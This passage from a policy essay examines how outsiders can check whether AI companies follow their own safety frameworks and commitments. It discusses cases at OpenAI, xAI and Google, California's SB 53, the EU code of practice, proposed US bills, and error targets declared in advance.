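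The OpenAI case is weaker evidence that companies generally respond this way. Outsiders hear about the models that companies announce they have shelved, but they cannot count the models that did badly in internal tests and were released anyway. They also cannot tell how OpenAI corrected the problem. If it trained the next model until it passed the same tests, the improvement may be narrower than the new results suggest. Results for the shelved model on tests not used in the retraining would help show whether this happened, but companies rarely publish much about models they do not release.

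OpenAI had interpreted its rules more generously in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had classed as "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. But it called the wording ambiguous and said that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It also said that it had no robust way to test for that ability, so under its interpretation nobody could reliably establish that the rule applied.

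Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the question before the model went on sale.

### Who checks

Outsiders seldom have enough information to notice when a company has departed from its own method. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that it had wrongly described its test of harmful requests in earlier cards as covering six languages, when it had run only the English prompts. On the full test, the two versions of Grok 4.1 answered 7% and 5% of harmful requests, compared with the 0% that xAI had reported for Grok 4 Fast. xAI warned that the old and new figures were not comparable. Users had relied on the wrong description for months before xAI corrected it.

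In its framework, Google promised new safety tests whenever an update materially increased performance. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on one reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had run additional tests and found the model safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The timing suggests this but does not prove it.

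In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues checked companies' compliance more systematically. Fifteen companies signed eight commitments on safety, security and public trust in 2023, and Apple signed them in 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators using the original wording, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024.

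The average score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average score for this was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate evidence published by the company itself, not that the company broke its promise. The companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments. A company that describes mediocre security in detail may therefore outscore one that keeps quiet about excellent security, which scores zero. Companies also have a good reason to keep quiet, since a detailed account of their security could help a thief. The scores measure how well outsiders can verify the promises, and on average outsiders could verify little more than half.

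The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored highest, and they may have done the same work without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what evidence would count as completion, and that companies report after six months what they did for each commitment.

### What the law makes binding

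Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large AI developers in California to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they have followed their framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

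SB 53 does not require frameworks to contain numerical limits or companies to use outside testing. A company must describe how far it uses outside evaluators, but it may hardly use them. xAI's MASK limit became legally relevant when the company included it in the framework it wrote to comply with the law. Because numerical limits are optional, xAI could publish a framework without one half a year later.

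The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Gallagher reported in 2026 that Anthropic was approaching $20 billion in revenue a year. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The money alone would not deter a company from releasing a valuable model, though the publicity and lawsuits that followed a fine could still matter.

The European Union's rules have larger penalties. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The European Commission can fine a developer of these models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to its requests for information. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million.

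The code also asks developers of the most capable models to bring in independent outside evaluators. A developer can skip this if its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The code has visibly influenced what companies write. xAI's June 2026 framework uses its terms, including "risk tiers" and "safety margins", in place of a number that outsiders could check.

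SB 53 and the EU code both cover models used inside companies to some extent. Rules about releases do not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research, which is where the speed-up METR measured takes place. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries. The EU code requires developers to describe how they use their models, including in building other models. Neither specifies in detail what information companies must provide.

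Charnock and colleagues propose filling this gap with specific questions, such as what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and how long models work without human guidance. Such questions would leave companies less freedom to choose what to report after seeing the answers. To avoid exposing trade secrets, companies would publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment divided information in a similar way.

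Members of the US Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up government evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
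- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally do to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of them is law. In March 2026 the White House had instead recommended overriding state AI laws without any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification.

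Outside testing under these proposals would remove much of the developer's choice over method, as Rule A does in the numerical example, but it would not settle who writes the standards. Gallagher compares the present system to a company writing the accounting rules for its own audit, and notes that in American finance a separate body, supervised by the securities regulator, writes those rules. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is a strength because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. These positions are compatible if an expert body, rather than a legislature, writes and updates the standards.

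### Error targets declared in advance

The European Union's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, has a similar weakness. Platforms must report how accurate their automated removal of posts is and how they calculated the figure, but they do not have to promise any level of accuracy beforehand. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, November 2026) proposes that platforms also declare an error target in advance. The paper is theoretical and includes no test on real data. All three authors work at Meta, which has to comply with the law.

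Publishing a metric does not commit a company to a target. A platform that reports an error rate of 4.7% has missed a target only if it had set one, such as a promise to keep the rate at or below 3%.

The platform's own records could reveal such a failure without any special audit. When a user appeals and the platform restores the post, it has conceded that the removal was wrong. These concessions are a minimum count of its mistakes, because some people with a good case never appeal. The platform has missed its target if

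*(1 − ε) × R / D > b*

Here *D* is the number of removals, *R* is how many of them the platform reversed on appeal, *b* is the error rate it promised not to exceed, and *ε* is the share of reversals that were not real mistakes, such as posts restored out of goodwill.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, reverses 47,000 of those removals, and has a target error rate of 3%. To meet the target, it can have made at most 30,000 mistakes. It has therefore missed the target unless at least 17,000 of the reversals (36.2%) did not correct real mistakes, which would be a strange claim for a platform to make about its own decisions. The reversals that did correct real mistakes give a minimum count of mistakes, even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative. If fewer people appeal, that count falls further below the true number, but it cannot exceed it.

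A high reversal rate can show that a platform makes many mistakes, but a low rate doesn't show that it makes few. A platform with few reversals may be accurate, or its users may have given up on appeals. A platform could also lower its rate by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any mistakes. And if users can appeal only 20,000 of the million removals, the reversal rate can never exceed 2%, so a platform with a 3% target would pass the check however bad its decisions were. Agarwal and colleagues want such results reported as uninformative, under a standard set before anyone sees the data.

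They also want a target that does not depend on appeals. The law does not define accuracy, so a platform can define it as the share of removals that it did not reverse. The figure would then improve whenever the platform granted fewer appeals, and appeals could not be used to check it.

Agarwal and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. A platform that can be embarrassed by missing a target will set an easy one. It can also change the population that the target covers instead of improving. Setting targets for every country, language and type of post would be a heavy burden, and small markets would produce too few cases to learn much from. The proposal would require companies to publish the target they use internally, explain every revision and keep a fixed definition of what the target covers. Companies could still choose their own method as long as they disclosed it,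 so a declared target gives less protection against manipulation than a fixed method would.

For AI, such a check would work best where people notice the harm and complain. Suppose a developer promises that its agent will damage customers' files in at most one task in 100,000, and the agent carries out 50 million tasks in a month. The promise allows 500 cases. If the company's support staff confirm 800, it has missed the target, even if other customers never reported damage. The check would be nearly useless for weapons advice, because people who obtain it don't complain.

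xAI's MASK limit was an error target declared in advance, and it ran into most of these objections. The company chose an easy number, treated a programming model as outside the rule, changed the test and finally left the number out. Had it fixed the models covered, the version of the test and the grading along with the limit, it could not have argued that 71.9% was acceptable for a programming model without openly changing its rule. Even in its loose form, the limit let outsiders identify two releases as broken promises within a month of its publication.
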